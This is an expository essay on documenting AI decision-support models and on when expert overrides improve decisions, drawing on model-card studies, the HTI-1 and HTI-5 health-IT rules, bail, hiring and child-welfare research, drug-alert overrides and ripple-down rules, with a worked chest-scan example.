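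Uncertain labels make accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose a model agrees with its labels on 90% of scans, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If there are only two possible answers, the model's real accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if it disagreed only with correct labels, to 100%, if it disagreed exactly where the labels were wrong. The label entry should therefore include who assigned the labels, what those people could see, and how often they disagreed with each other.

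### One entry and the override it justifies

Here is what the record for our chest-scan model might look like, with invented details.

| Entry | Chest-scan model |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults at four hospitals, 2019 to 2022. Nobody with earlier lung surgery |
| Label | "Cancer" means that at least two of three radiologists found the spot suspicious from that scan alone. No biopsy results |
| Missing inputs | Earlier scans, surgical notes, symptoms |
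| Failure condition | The model marks scars from lung surgery. Of 40 marked scars in a local test, 34 were harmless. In 30 of the 40, the scar had not changed since an earlier scan, and none of those 30 was cancer |
| Last check | 12 May 2026, on 600 scans from this hospital's old scanner |

A man had part of his right lung removed four years ago. The model gives his scan a score of 87 and draws a box around a thick line near the site of the operation. The radiologist might suspect a scar anyway, but the score could easily make her doubt herself. She reads in the record that the developers trained the model without patients like him, that it can't compare this scan with his earlier ones, and that it often marks scars. She opens his scan from two years ago and finds the same line, unchanged in shape and width. She overrides the recommendation and selects "surgical scar, unchanged" as her reason.

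Overriding the model on marked scars would usually be right, since 85% of the forty were harmless. But if she dismissed them all, she would miss six cancers, all among the ten scars that had changed or had no earlier scan to compare. The same entry that justifies her override for this man is therefore a reason not to override the model for the next patient, whose scar has grown.

The hospital can also use the numbers to judge how much to trust the entry. If 10% of unchanged scars were cancer, the hospital would still have about a 4% chance of finding none in a sample of thirty. It might reasonably schedule another scan for patients with unchanged scars until it has seen more of these cases. If the record had only warned that the model "may be less reliable after surgery", nobody could have made this judgement.

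Someone had to find those forty scars and follow up the patients, and the company that built the model probably couldn't do that for this hospital. The numbers also go out of date, so if the hospital has since replaced its scanner, the radiologist can't be sure they still apply.

### What writing the record does for developers

Developers seldom write documentation this useful unless they are required to. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined almost 75,000 models that developers had shared on the website Hugging Face by October 2022. About 43% had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They then used a program to search the 32,111 cards for each of the usual sections.

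| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Only 30% of the limitations sections discussed the limits of the data, or about 5% of all cards. The evaluation sections tended to give one overall score, which can hide poor results for a particular group of patients.

Bhat and colleagues closely read a smaller set of 132 documents, checking for 22 kinds of information. They found that 18 of the 22 appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% of the documents described situations in which people should not use the model. Companies' cards generally did better than those on Hugging Face, so a hospital's supplier might do better than these averages. Even so, one company wrote little more about ethics than that it had left demographic data out of the model. As the care-management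 algorithm shows, leaving out race doesn't make a model unbiased if the label is already racially biased.

By July 2024, Hugging Face had about 450,000 model cards. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found that only 14% of them mentioned risks and that 96% of those had copied the text from other cards, so fewer than 1% of all cards had original text about risks. Copying can be reasonable when one model is built on another, since the new model may inherit the old one's faults. But a developer who copies the text may not have considered whether it fits the new model.

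Bhat and colleagues tested whether a better tool can make developers think. Their tool, DocML, adds a panel to the software in which data scientists write code. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains what belongs in each, and warns about empty sections when the user exports the card. The researchers randomly split 16 data scientists into two groups of eight and gave the tool to one group. They gave both groups an incomplete model card that contradicted the code in three places, without mentioning the contradictions. Participants had about 40 minutes to choose a model, build another and update the documentation.

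| | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who wrote about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Contradictions corrected | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The tool may have broadened what people wrote about, but the groups are very small. If three of the sixteen were going to mention ethics anyway, there would be a 10% chance that all three were in the DocML group. The second row is more worrying for an expert who has to rely on the card, because participants with the tool left most of the contradictions in place, as did those without it. DocML did help them find the relevant code and keep their notes consistent, which might matter more over months than it did in 40 minutes.

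Neither study followed developers for long enough to show whether the models themselves improved. For example, a developer who writes "we trained this on one make of scanner" may then collect scans from another.

### What the record does for people who choose a model

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affect how often people download a model. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a card of about 600 words for each of 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, and compared average weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after. Another 92 poorly documented models served as a control group.

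The analysis subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the models that received cards, so that a general rise or fall in downloads doesn't look like an effect of the cards:

*effect = (after − before, with new cards) − (after − before, without new cards)*

Downloads of the 26 models given cards in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. In the second batch, downloads of the 16 models given cards rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change.

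Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is hard to accept, because the holiday fell on 24 November 2022, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have affected the control models too. With so few models, one or two that suddenly became popular could have produced much of the difference.

Downloads are also an odd measure of whether people understood a model card, because a card that clearly explains a model's weaknesses should sometimes discourage people from downloading it. If downloads rise, the card may have helped people find a suitable model, or it may only have made the model look more professional.

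RiskRAG comes closer to measuring a decision. Rao and colleagues designed a report that lists a model's risks for particular uses in order of importance and suggests what to do about each. They asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two AI models for tasks in the media industry. The participants preferred these reports to ordinary model cards, chose more cautiously and justified their choices better.

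This is encouraging for a hospital committee choosing between two chest-scan models. But the committee has days to compare documents, while a radiologist has minutes to decide about a patient, with the model's score already on her screen. Someone who argues well about which model to buy may still not notice when that model gets a scan wrong.

### What the record does for the expert with a case

Most AI documentation is written for developers rather than for end users such as radiologists. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 proposals for documenting AI and found that developers made up 61% of the intended audience and end users 11%.

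Experts in the chest x-ray and heart-sound experiments received something like a model card and still made the mistakes it might be expected to prevent. But everyone in each experiment received the same description, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse without it.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) is a closer test. The researchers gave people short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular kinds of case, much like the failure condition in our example. Across 225 participants and three tasks (spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds), they found that the descriptions can make people more accurate. The descriptions helped people recognise the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was strong. This is the best evidence for an assumption record, but the participants were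 not specialists and were not working through a long day of patients.

Results with clinicians are less hopeful. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, some of them with help from a deliberately biased model. The biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from 73.0%. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of what the model had relied on, which could have revealed the bias. They did only 2.3 points better than those without heat maps, a difference that could be due to chance. Written records might work better, because a sentence about surgical scars needs less interpretation than a heat map. Still, the trial shows that clinicians can be given evidence of a model's fault and not act on it.

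What seems to be missing is a trial that gives some experts an assumption record, withholds it from others, and counts how many of the model's errors each group corrects. It would not have to be enormous. Suppose radiologists without the record correct half of the model's errors, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 65%. They would need about 170 judgements of wrong recommendations in each group, for example from 17 radiologists who each see ten. (They would need somewhat more in practice, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.)

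The researchers would also have to count harmful overrides, in which a radiologist rejects a correct result. A record full of warnings could make radiologists distrust the model in general, and so catch more of its errors simply by disagreeing with it more often. A third group could see a single relevant warning beside the score, such as "not tested after lung surgery", only on the scans to which it applies. This would test whether the information helps when radiologists don't have to find it in time themselves.

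### A rule that required records and its repeal

The United States recently tried requiring this kind of documentation in hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all nonfederal acute-care hospitals use certified software, partly because Medicare payments depend on it.

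ONC finalised its HTI-1 rule in December 2023 and published the full text the following month (ONC, 2024). For software that makes predictions about patients, the rule required 31 "source attributes", which amount to a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to make the attributes available to users in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

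Much of our assumption record could fit into such a list. But the rule required developers to make information available, and doctors did not have to open it. A link to a page about training data is also very different from a warning beside the score of a man who has had lung surgery.

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the requirement entirely. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency's reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish to deregulate AI. The first reason could give the impression that someone had tested whether the attributes help doctors and found that they don't.

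ONC gave more modest reasons in its proposal, which the California Department of Justice quotes. ONC argued that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with the attributes. It knew of no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had ever accessed, recorded or modified one, and of no research showing that the requirement had improved how healthcare organisations evaluate and use AI. It also reported complaints from certified developers that their competitors didn't face the same rule, and expected that removing the rule would encourage innovation.

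Documentation that nobody opens can't change a decision, so the point about usage has some merit. But the requirement had been fully in place for just under a year when ONC published its proposal. Any records of who opened the attributes would mostly belong to software companies and hospitals, which had little reason to publish them. ONC could have asked for those records before concluding that nobody was reading the attributes.

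California objected in a February 2026 letter. Its Department of Justice had been investigating healthcare algorithms since 2022, and many of the hospitals it contacted relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. The hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models, and vendors often kept important details secret. The letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of roughly 150 respondents rated transparency as important. California argued that ONC should improve model cards if doctors find them hard to use.

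The two sides were mostly talking about different readers. ONC doubted that clinicians use the attributes during their work, while California's evidence was largely about hospitals that have to choose and check a tool. Both could be right, since a busy doctor may never open a list that the hospital's purchasing committee may still need. California's evidence is also about demand for transparency, and people who say transparency is important don't necessarily read what they receive. Neither side had measured whether the attributes changed a diagnosis.

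ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep the requirements for decision-support tools unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The final rule of 28 October 2026 drops 14 of the 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 ONC had proposed to drop, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. But it still removes the source attributes and a requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools. It takes effect on 28 December 2026.

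Hospitals can still ask for the same information when they sign a contract. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that commenters had warned the rule would shift the work of checking software from developers to hospitals. It also says that ONC expects developers to invest their savings in new products and doesn't expect them to lower their prices. A large hospital chain can probably insist on a good assumption record, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever record the developer provides.

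Some of the legal duties that made the information useful also remain. Under federal anti-discrimination rules, healthcare providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability. They will now have to do so without a guaranteed list of those inputs. (The EU is moving in the other direction, since its AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to give users information of this kind.)

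### Giving someone the job of challenging the record

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. The guidance asked banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails. This differs from approaches that depend on busy experts reading documents while they work.

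The guidance then asked for people to use that documentation to challenge the model. It called this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to be objective. They need the competence to find faults, incentives that don't reward approval, and enough influence to get the model changed. The guidance asked them to examine the reasoning behind the model, monitor the model in use, compare its predictions with outcomes, and review it at least once a year. The guidance also covered models that banks bought, even when the vendor kept some details secret.

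These requirements resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for a person overseeing a system, but the guidance applied them to a reviewer with time set aside for the job. In our hospital, such a reviewer might read that the training data included nobody with earlier lung surgery and then count how many of the hospital's own patients have had it. If there are 600 a year, the reviewer could have the software hide the model's score for those patients, so that a radiologist reads their scans unaided. All of them would then benefit from the record, even if the radiologist on duty had never opened it.

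This gives more control to the hospital than to the individual radiologist. It also works only for problems that someone can describe in advance, so the radiologist still has to handle scans that fit no rule.

Independent review can also fail. In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's internal reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large portfolio of trades. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. The reviewers knew this was a weakness but accepted a promise to automate the spreadsheets later. The bank's own investigation afterwards found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers where its author had meant to use their average. The mistake made the portfolio look less risky than it was, and it was one of the causes of the bank's loss of about six billion dollars on the trades.

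## Do expert overrides improve decisions, and does recording them help?

Independent reviewers examine a model only a few times a year, so day to day the expert who overrides it is usually the only person who can correct it. The plan to log overrides with reasons assumes that they are worth learning from, and researchers have tested that assumption in hiring, courts, child welfare and retail.

### Decisions with a missing outcome

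An override is hard to judge because people often see only the result of the decision they made. Suppose a bank's model recommends a loan and a loan officer refuses it. The applicant never gets the loan, so nobody finds out whether the refusal was a mistake. If she grants a loan that the model advised against, the bank eventually learns whether it is repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have an observed outcome.

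The loan officer's override log could look respectable however bad her judgement is, because it doesn't show whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. Suppose she grants 100 loans against the model's advice and 85 of the borrowers repay. She also refuses 100 loans that the model recommended. If 95 of those applicants would have repaid, nearly all her refusals lost the bank a good customer. If only 50 would have, she may have saved it from heavy losses.

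Employers have a similar problem with the applicants they reject. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test whose algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red, based on how earlier workers' answers related to their later performance. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire anyone. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer. This was valuable to the firms because workers spent their first few weeks in paid training and the median worker left after 99 days.

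Hoffman and colleagues then compared 445 managers by how often they made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers, not ones who left sooner.

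Nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, but some applicants whom managers passed over were hired in a later month. The greens among them stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. Greens and yellows passed over in favour of a red stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red. This comparison covers only applicants who were still available later, and they may differ from those the firms never hired.

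The firms' data also didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be yellows hired after every green had turned the job down. The result held when the researchers kept only groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for skilled work, where an interviewer has more to find out.

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new offence outside, so a judge who detains someone never learns whether it was necessary. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated what would have happened if detained defendants had been released. They examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release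 or detention.

The method works because the court assigns judges more or less at random, so each judge faces a similar mix of defendants. To use invented numbers, suppose the algorithm would release everyone with a score of 20 or less. One judge releases 80% of that group, and 10% of those released get into trouble before trial. Another releases 90%, and 11% get into trouble. If that trend continues, a judge who released the whole group would see 12% get into trouble, so 12% is the estimate for the algorithm.

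The next step is to find a judge who releases the same share of all her defendants as the algorithm would with that cutoff. If 14% of the people she releases get into trouble, her choices are 2 percentage points worse than the algorithm's. The release rates need to match because a lenient judge might agree with the algorithm about who is riskiest and override it only to release more people. When the two are compared at the same release rate, her result will match the algorithm's.

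The judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. On average, their discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

These figures depend on the trend continuing to the point where a judge releases everyone, and on judges caring only about the risks the law tells them to consider. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues extended the trend in a different way or counted only one type of misconduct. If they had not extended the trend at all, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

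A court couldn't reliably use these results to pick out the best judges and let only them override the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise, even with an average of several hundred cases per judge.

### Overrides that helped

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what experts do when a model's output is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each call, based on county records about the family. For the highest-risk calls, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so some calls got the wrong score.

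In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and analysed 11,802 referrals. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. When the correct score was high enough to call for an investigation, they were about equally likely to investigate whatever score was displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

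They were worse at rejecting false alarms. They investigated 66% of the calls that the system flagged as mandatory and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Needing a supervisor's approval to reject a flagged call may have discouraged them from rejecting more.

This result is compatible with the bail study because the two studies tested different abilities. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with the score the model would have given if its inputs had been correct. They found that the workers could often tell when the model had bad data, but this doesn't show that the workers judged risk better than a model with good data. The bail judges were overriding an algorithm that worked as intended.

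Later investigations offer some support for the workers' choices. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But the evidence is again incomplete, because nobody visited the families whose calls the workers rejected.

A retailer of replacement car parts ran an experiment to measure the outcomes of both following a data-driven tool and overriding it. For each product, it randomly assigned stores to follow either the tool or the merchant who had overridden it. Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that a tool has little sales history for a new product, while a merchant may know why customers want it.

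Sales forecasts are even easier to check, because the actual sales show how good both forecasts were. If the software predicts 1,000 units, a planner changes this to 1,100 and the company sells 1,060, the planner has reduced the error from 60 units to 40. (This fails if the product sells out, because sales then show only how much the company had in stock.)

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. When planners raised a forecast, they were much less likely to improve it than when they lowered it, and they more often moved it in the wrong direction.

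### What separates a good override from a bad one

The best reason to override a model is relevant information that it doesn't have. Campagner and colleagues cite a mathematical result consistent with this. In general, no fixed rule for combining a person's answer with a model's can beat both if it uses only their overall accuracy. Any improvement has to come from something about the particular case.

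The bail judges show that having extra information isn't enough to improve decisions. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so Angelova and colleagues think the difference lies in how they used what the algorithm didn't know. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

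A radiologist can override a model for good or bad reasons. She has a good reason to reject its recommendation if a spot looks the same on an earlier scan that the model never saw. But she may also recall a patient only because she missed a cancer in someone else last week. The two overrides would look the same in a log that didn't record reasons.

The size of a change can suggest how much the expert knew. A planner who cuts a forecast from 1,000 to 400 has probably learned something important, such as that a big customer has cancelled. One who raises it from 1,000 to 1,020 may just be tinkering. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that planners adjusted forecasts too often, and asked whether accuracy would suffer if they made half as many changes. A radiologist's decision to recall a patient has no size, but the hospital can still check the direction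 of her overrides. If nearly all her harmful overrides send patients home, she needs different advice from a colleague who recalls too many.

Workload probably matters too, although these studies didn't isolate its effect. The hotline workers could look up the county records that fed the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think that having time to inspect them helped. The workers had also learned the job before they began using the model. The bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided beforehand from a written report. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept an automated reminder for each additional one they received during the same patient's visit. Some overrides may therefore not reflect any opinion about the case.

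An override can also reflect who would be blamed for a bad outcome. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025) that the predictions of risk stayed the same, so the judges weren't responding to new information about the defendant. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge would face, since a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the release goes badly.

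Stronger incentives don't necessarily lead to better overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Experts also need to find out when they were wrong. A sales planner finds out within weeks, but a judge never does for the people she detains. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that let local managers set prices, which they tended to raise for expensive drugs. Follow-up laboratory experiments suggested that practice and immediate feedback could reduce such biases. The managers weren't overriding a learned model, so this is only indirect evidence, but it still supports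 sending radiologists the follow-up results of their overrides, including a sample of the patients they sent home.

### What doctors write when they override an alert

Hospitals have long recorded overrides of drug alerts. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly, the software displays a warning, and she often has to select or type a reason before continuing. We can learn from these alerts what happens to the reasons doctors give, but not how doctors respond to a learned model, because most of the alerts follow rules that people wrote.

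In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode drug safety alerts at rates between 49% and 96%. Many of these overrides are sensible, since an alert may concern a combination of drugs that the patient has taken safely for years.

The reasons prescribers give for overriding alerts are less reliable than their decisions to override. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues checked 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts against patients' records and judged 68% of them appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber said they would monitor the patient as recommended, but the records showed that they did so in only 43. In another 78 of the 496, the prescriber said the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but nothing in the record confirmed it.

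Some prescribers may have monitored a patient without recording it. The researchers also chose the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and they may be more careless than their colleagues. Even so, a hospital that counted "will monitor" as evidence of monitoring would have been wrong in most of those cases.

Recorded reasons for overrides can be very useful when somebody reads them. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read what clinicians at a large American health system had typed when they overrode alerts. They examined 120 alert rules with at least ten comments each and found that 62 were broken. A broken rule might, for example, keep prompting clinicians to order a test that the patient has already had.

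They then tried to find the broken rules automatically. Ranking the rules by number of comments worked slightly worse than chance, with only eight of the top 20 broken. Searching the comments for words that suggest irritation worked much better, with 16 of the top 20 broken. Clinicians had been reporting these faults in the comments for some time, but nobody was using the comments to find them.

Asking people for a reason collects information, but it also slows them down and makes them justify themselves, whether or not anyone reads the answer. Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested this in 47 American primary care practices in a trial published in 2016. Some clinicians were asked to type a justification whenever they prescribed antibiotics for a respiratory infection that antibiotics don't help. The justification appeared in the patient's record, and if they left it blank, the record said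 that they had given none.

| | Inappropriate prescribing before | Inappropriate prescribing after |
|---|---|---|
| Justification required | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| Comparison practices | 24.1% | 13.1% |

Inappropriate prescribing fell by about 7 percentage points more in the practices with the requirement than in the comparison practices. It rose again in the year after the requirement ended, so the clinicians had apparently not formed a lasting habit.

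This trial comes closest to testing whether requiring a reason makes experts more careful, as Lebovitz and colleagues hope, or less willing to correct a tool, as Sterz and colleagues fear. Requiring a reason clearly changes what people do. But almost every antibiotic prescription in the trial was inappropriate by design, so discouraging prescriptions was bound to help. When an expert's overrides are often right, the same requirement could suppress corrections as well as mistakes.

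Making an alert harder to override can harm patients. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues made an alert about a dangerous combination of a blood thinner and an antibiotic almost impossible to dismiss. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for treatment they needed.

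The two purposes need different forms. To slow people down, the hospital should ask for a written justification that colleagues will see, but only for rare overrides that are dangerous when wrong. To gather information, it should make the question quick to answer and keep the answers out of performance reviews, or people will select whichever reason attracts the least attention. It also needs to pay someone to read the answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether a hospital that does all this catches more of a model's errors than one that only counts overrides.

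### Turning an override into a rule

One method makes the expert's reason change the system immediately. In the late 1980s, Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney were maintaining an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. They noticed that experts rarely explain how they reached a conclusion. They explain why it is better than another one, and they do this by pointing to something about the case in front of them. Compton's group developed ripple-down rules to make use of this habit. It works as follows:

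1. The system gives its conclusion for a case. The expert rejects it and enters the right one.
2. The system retrieves the earlier case that led someone to write the rule it has just used, and lists how the two cases differ.
3. The expert chooses the difference that justifies the new conclusion.
4. The system stores this as an exception to the old rule and keeps the new case with it.

Suppose our hospital puts such a system between the chest-scan model and the radiologist. It starts with one rule, which recommends a recall if the model's score is above 50. Three patients who have had lung surgery then arrive, and each time the model marks a line at the site of the operation.

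| Patient | System's conclusion | Radiologist's conclusion | Feature she names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed: line unchanged since an earlier scan | Recall | No recall | Mark at the site of lung surgery |
| Beth: line thicker than on an earlier scan | No recall | Recall | Line has thickened |
| Carl: no earlier scan | No recall | New scan in three months | No earlier scan |

(The first rule has no earlier case to compare Ahmed with, so the radiologist can choose any of his features.) After Carl, the system contains these rules:

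- If the score is above 50, recall the patient.
  - Unless the mark is at the site of lung surgery: no recall.
    - Unless the line has thickened: recall.
    - Unless there is no earlier scan: new scan in three months.

Her first exception was too broad. It should have required the scar to be unchanged, but she didn't think of that with only Ahmed's scan in front of her. When Beth's case exposed the mistake, the system showed the expert how Beth differed from Ahmed and let her choose only from those differences. Any condition she chose would exclude Ahmed, so correcting Beth's result couldn't change his. The new exception also applies only to patients who have had lung surgery, so it can't change the results of anyone who hasn't.

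The method depends on the radiologist continuing to examine scans herself. After Ahmed's case and before Beth's, the system would have recommended no recall for every patient with a marked scar, including any with cancer. It corrected the rule only because the radiologist examined Beth's scan and disagreed.

Pathology laboratories have used ripple-down rules for decades to add comments to patients' test results. In the early 1990s, pathologists at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney maintained such a system without a programmer. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) describes a laboratory whose staff added more than 16,000 rules over 29 months while the system interpreted about six million cases, or roughly one new rule for every 375 cases.

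This is strong evidence that busy experts will keep correcting a system if each correction is easy and takes effect at once, but weaker evidence that the corrections were right. To show that they were, Compton and colleagues rely mainly on the laboratory's continued use of the system, and some of them worked for the company that sold it. Laboratory results also suit the method particularly well, because they come as numbers and named conditions that an expert can pick from a list.

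A neural network has nowhere to store an exception like Beth's. It uses the same internal numbers for every scan, so adjusting them to correct her result may also change Ahmed's. In severe cases, a network trained on new examples loses much of what it learned from old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The radiologist also can't see which earlier scan led to the network's mistake.

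The hospital can still use parts of the method. As in the example, it can put rules around the network for recorded features, such as surgery. It can also save every case in which follow-up confirmed a radiologist's correction, and run each new version of the network on all of them. This won't prevent an update from undoing an old correction, but the hospital would find out before using the new version on patients. Neither measure helps when the radiologist's only reason for a correction is that the shadow looks harmless, because the system can't turn that into a rule.

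### Training the model on its reviewers' decisions

Developers usually learn from overrides by retraining the model. The software saves the radiologist's final decision for each scan, and the developers use it as the correct answer when they train the next version. Some may give overrides extra weight because they assume the old model got those cases wrong.

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the next version of the model would learn from the joint decisions of the radiologist and the model, which were right on 895 scans. The model alone was right on 900.

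| Old model | Final decision | Scans | Effect of using the final decision as the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 870 | Confirms a correct answer |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Corrects an error |
| Wrong | Wrong | 75 | Confirms an error |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | Introduces an error |

Experts approve 75 of the model's 100 errors, which then go into the training data. If the developers give more weight to the 55 overrides, they will mostly be giving it to wrong decisions too.

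Radiologists' mistakes won't necessarily make the next model worse. If the mistakes follow no pattern, a model trained on thousands of scans may largely average them out. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous because the model can learn them. Of the 40 logged marks that radiologists dismissed as normal bone, three turned out to be nodules against a rib. If developers label all 40 as bone, the next version may stop marking nodules there. Radiologists would then have fewer marks to override, and the drop in overrides would make the model seem to have improved.

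Follow-up results make much better labels, but the hospital follows up the patients it recalls and may learn nothing for years about those it sends home. A bank that retrains its model only on loans it granted has the same problem. The hospital could have a second radiologist read a random sample of the dismissed marks without seeing the first decision, and arrange further scans where there is doubt. It should also record the first radiologist's initial judgement separately from her final decision, which may partly reflect the old model's output.

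De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues proposed another remedy in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). They suggest learning from experts' decisions only in the kinds of case where experts consistently agree, and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. This should filter out one person's odd habits, but it can't filter out a mistake the whole department makes, such as dismissing marks near the ribs too quickly.

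A model may not learn what an expert knew, even from accurate overrides. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted judges' decisions from the information available to the original algorithm. The worse judges did worse than the second algorithm, presumably because it left out their inconsistency, but the better judges outperformed it because they were using facts missing from its data.

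The same would happen if the hospital retrained its model on a good radiologist's decisions about surgical scars. The model doesn't receive the surgical notes, so it would learn only that she sometimes clears patients with high scores, and it might become less likely to mark thick lines in any patient. The developers can tell from her recorded reason, "surgical scar, unchanged", that the next version needs the surgical notes and the earlier scan.

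## Can expert judgement be written down, and does that keep the expert or replace them?

A reason like "surgical scar, unchanged" is specific and quick to type. Much of what a radiologist knows is harder to pass on, and advocates of knowledge management want the hospital to record it before she retires. The hospital can do so only if she or someone else can put her judgement into words. If they can, it has to consider whether it still needs her to make the decision.

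### Why experts struggle to explain themselves

Decades ago, people who built expert systems found that expert judgement was hard to write down. A specialist called a knowledge engineer would interview an expert, turn the answers into if-then rules, run the rules on past cases and go back to the expert with the mistakes. Getting the rules out of one person could take months, even though a computer could apply thousands of them in moments. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, saw this slow process as its main obstacle, and it became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

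Suppose an engineer asks our radiologist how she recognises an old scar. She says that its edges are smooth, and he writes a rule. The program then clears a patient with a smooth-edged tumour, and she objects that anyone could see it was in the wrong place for a scar. She hadn't mentioned position because she considers it so often that she no longer notices doing it. Each round adds an exception and takes another afternoon of her time.

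The rules also need upkeep. By 1987 XCON, a system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers, had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year.

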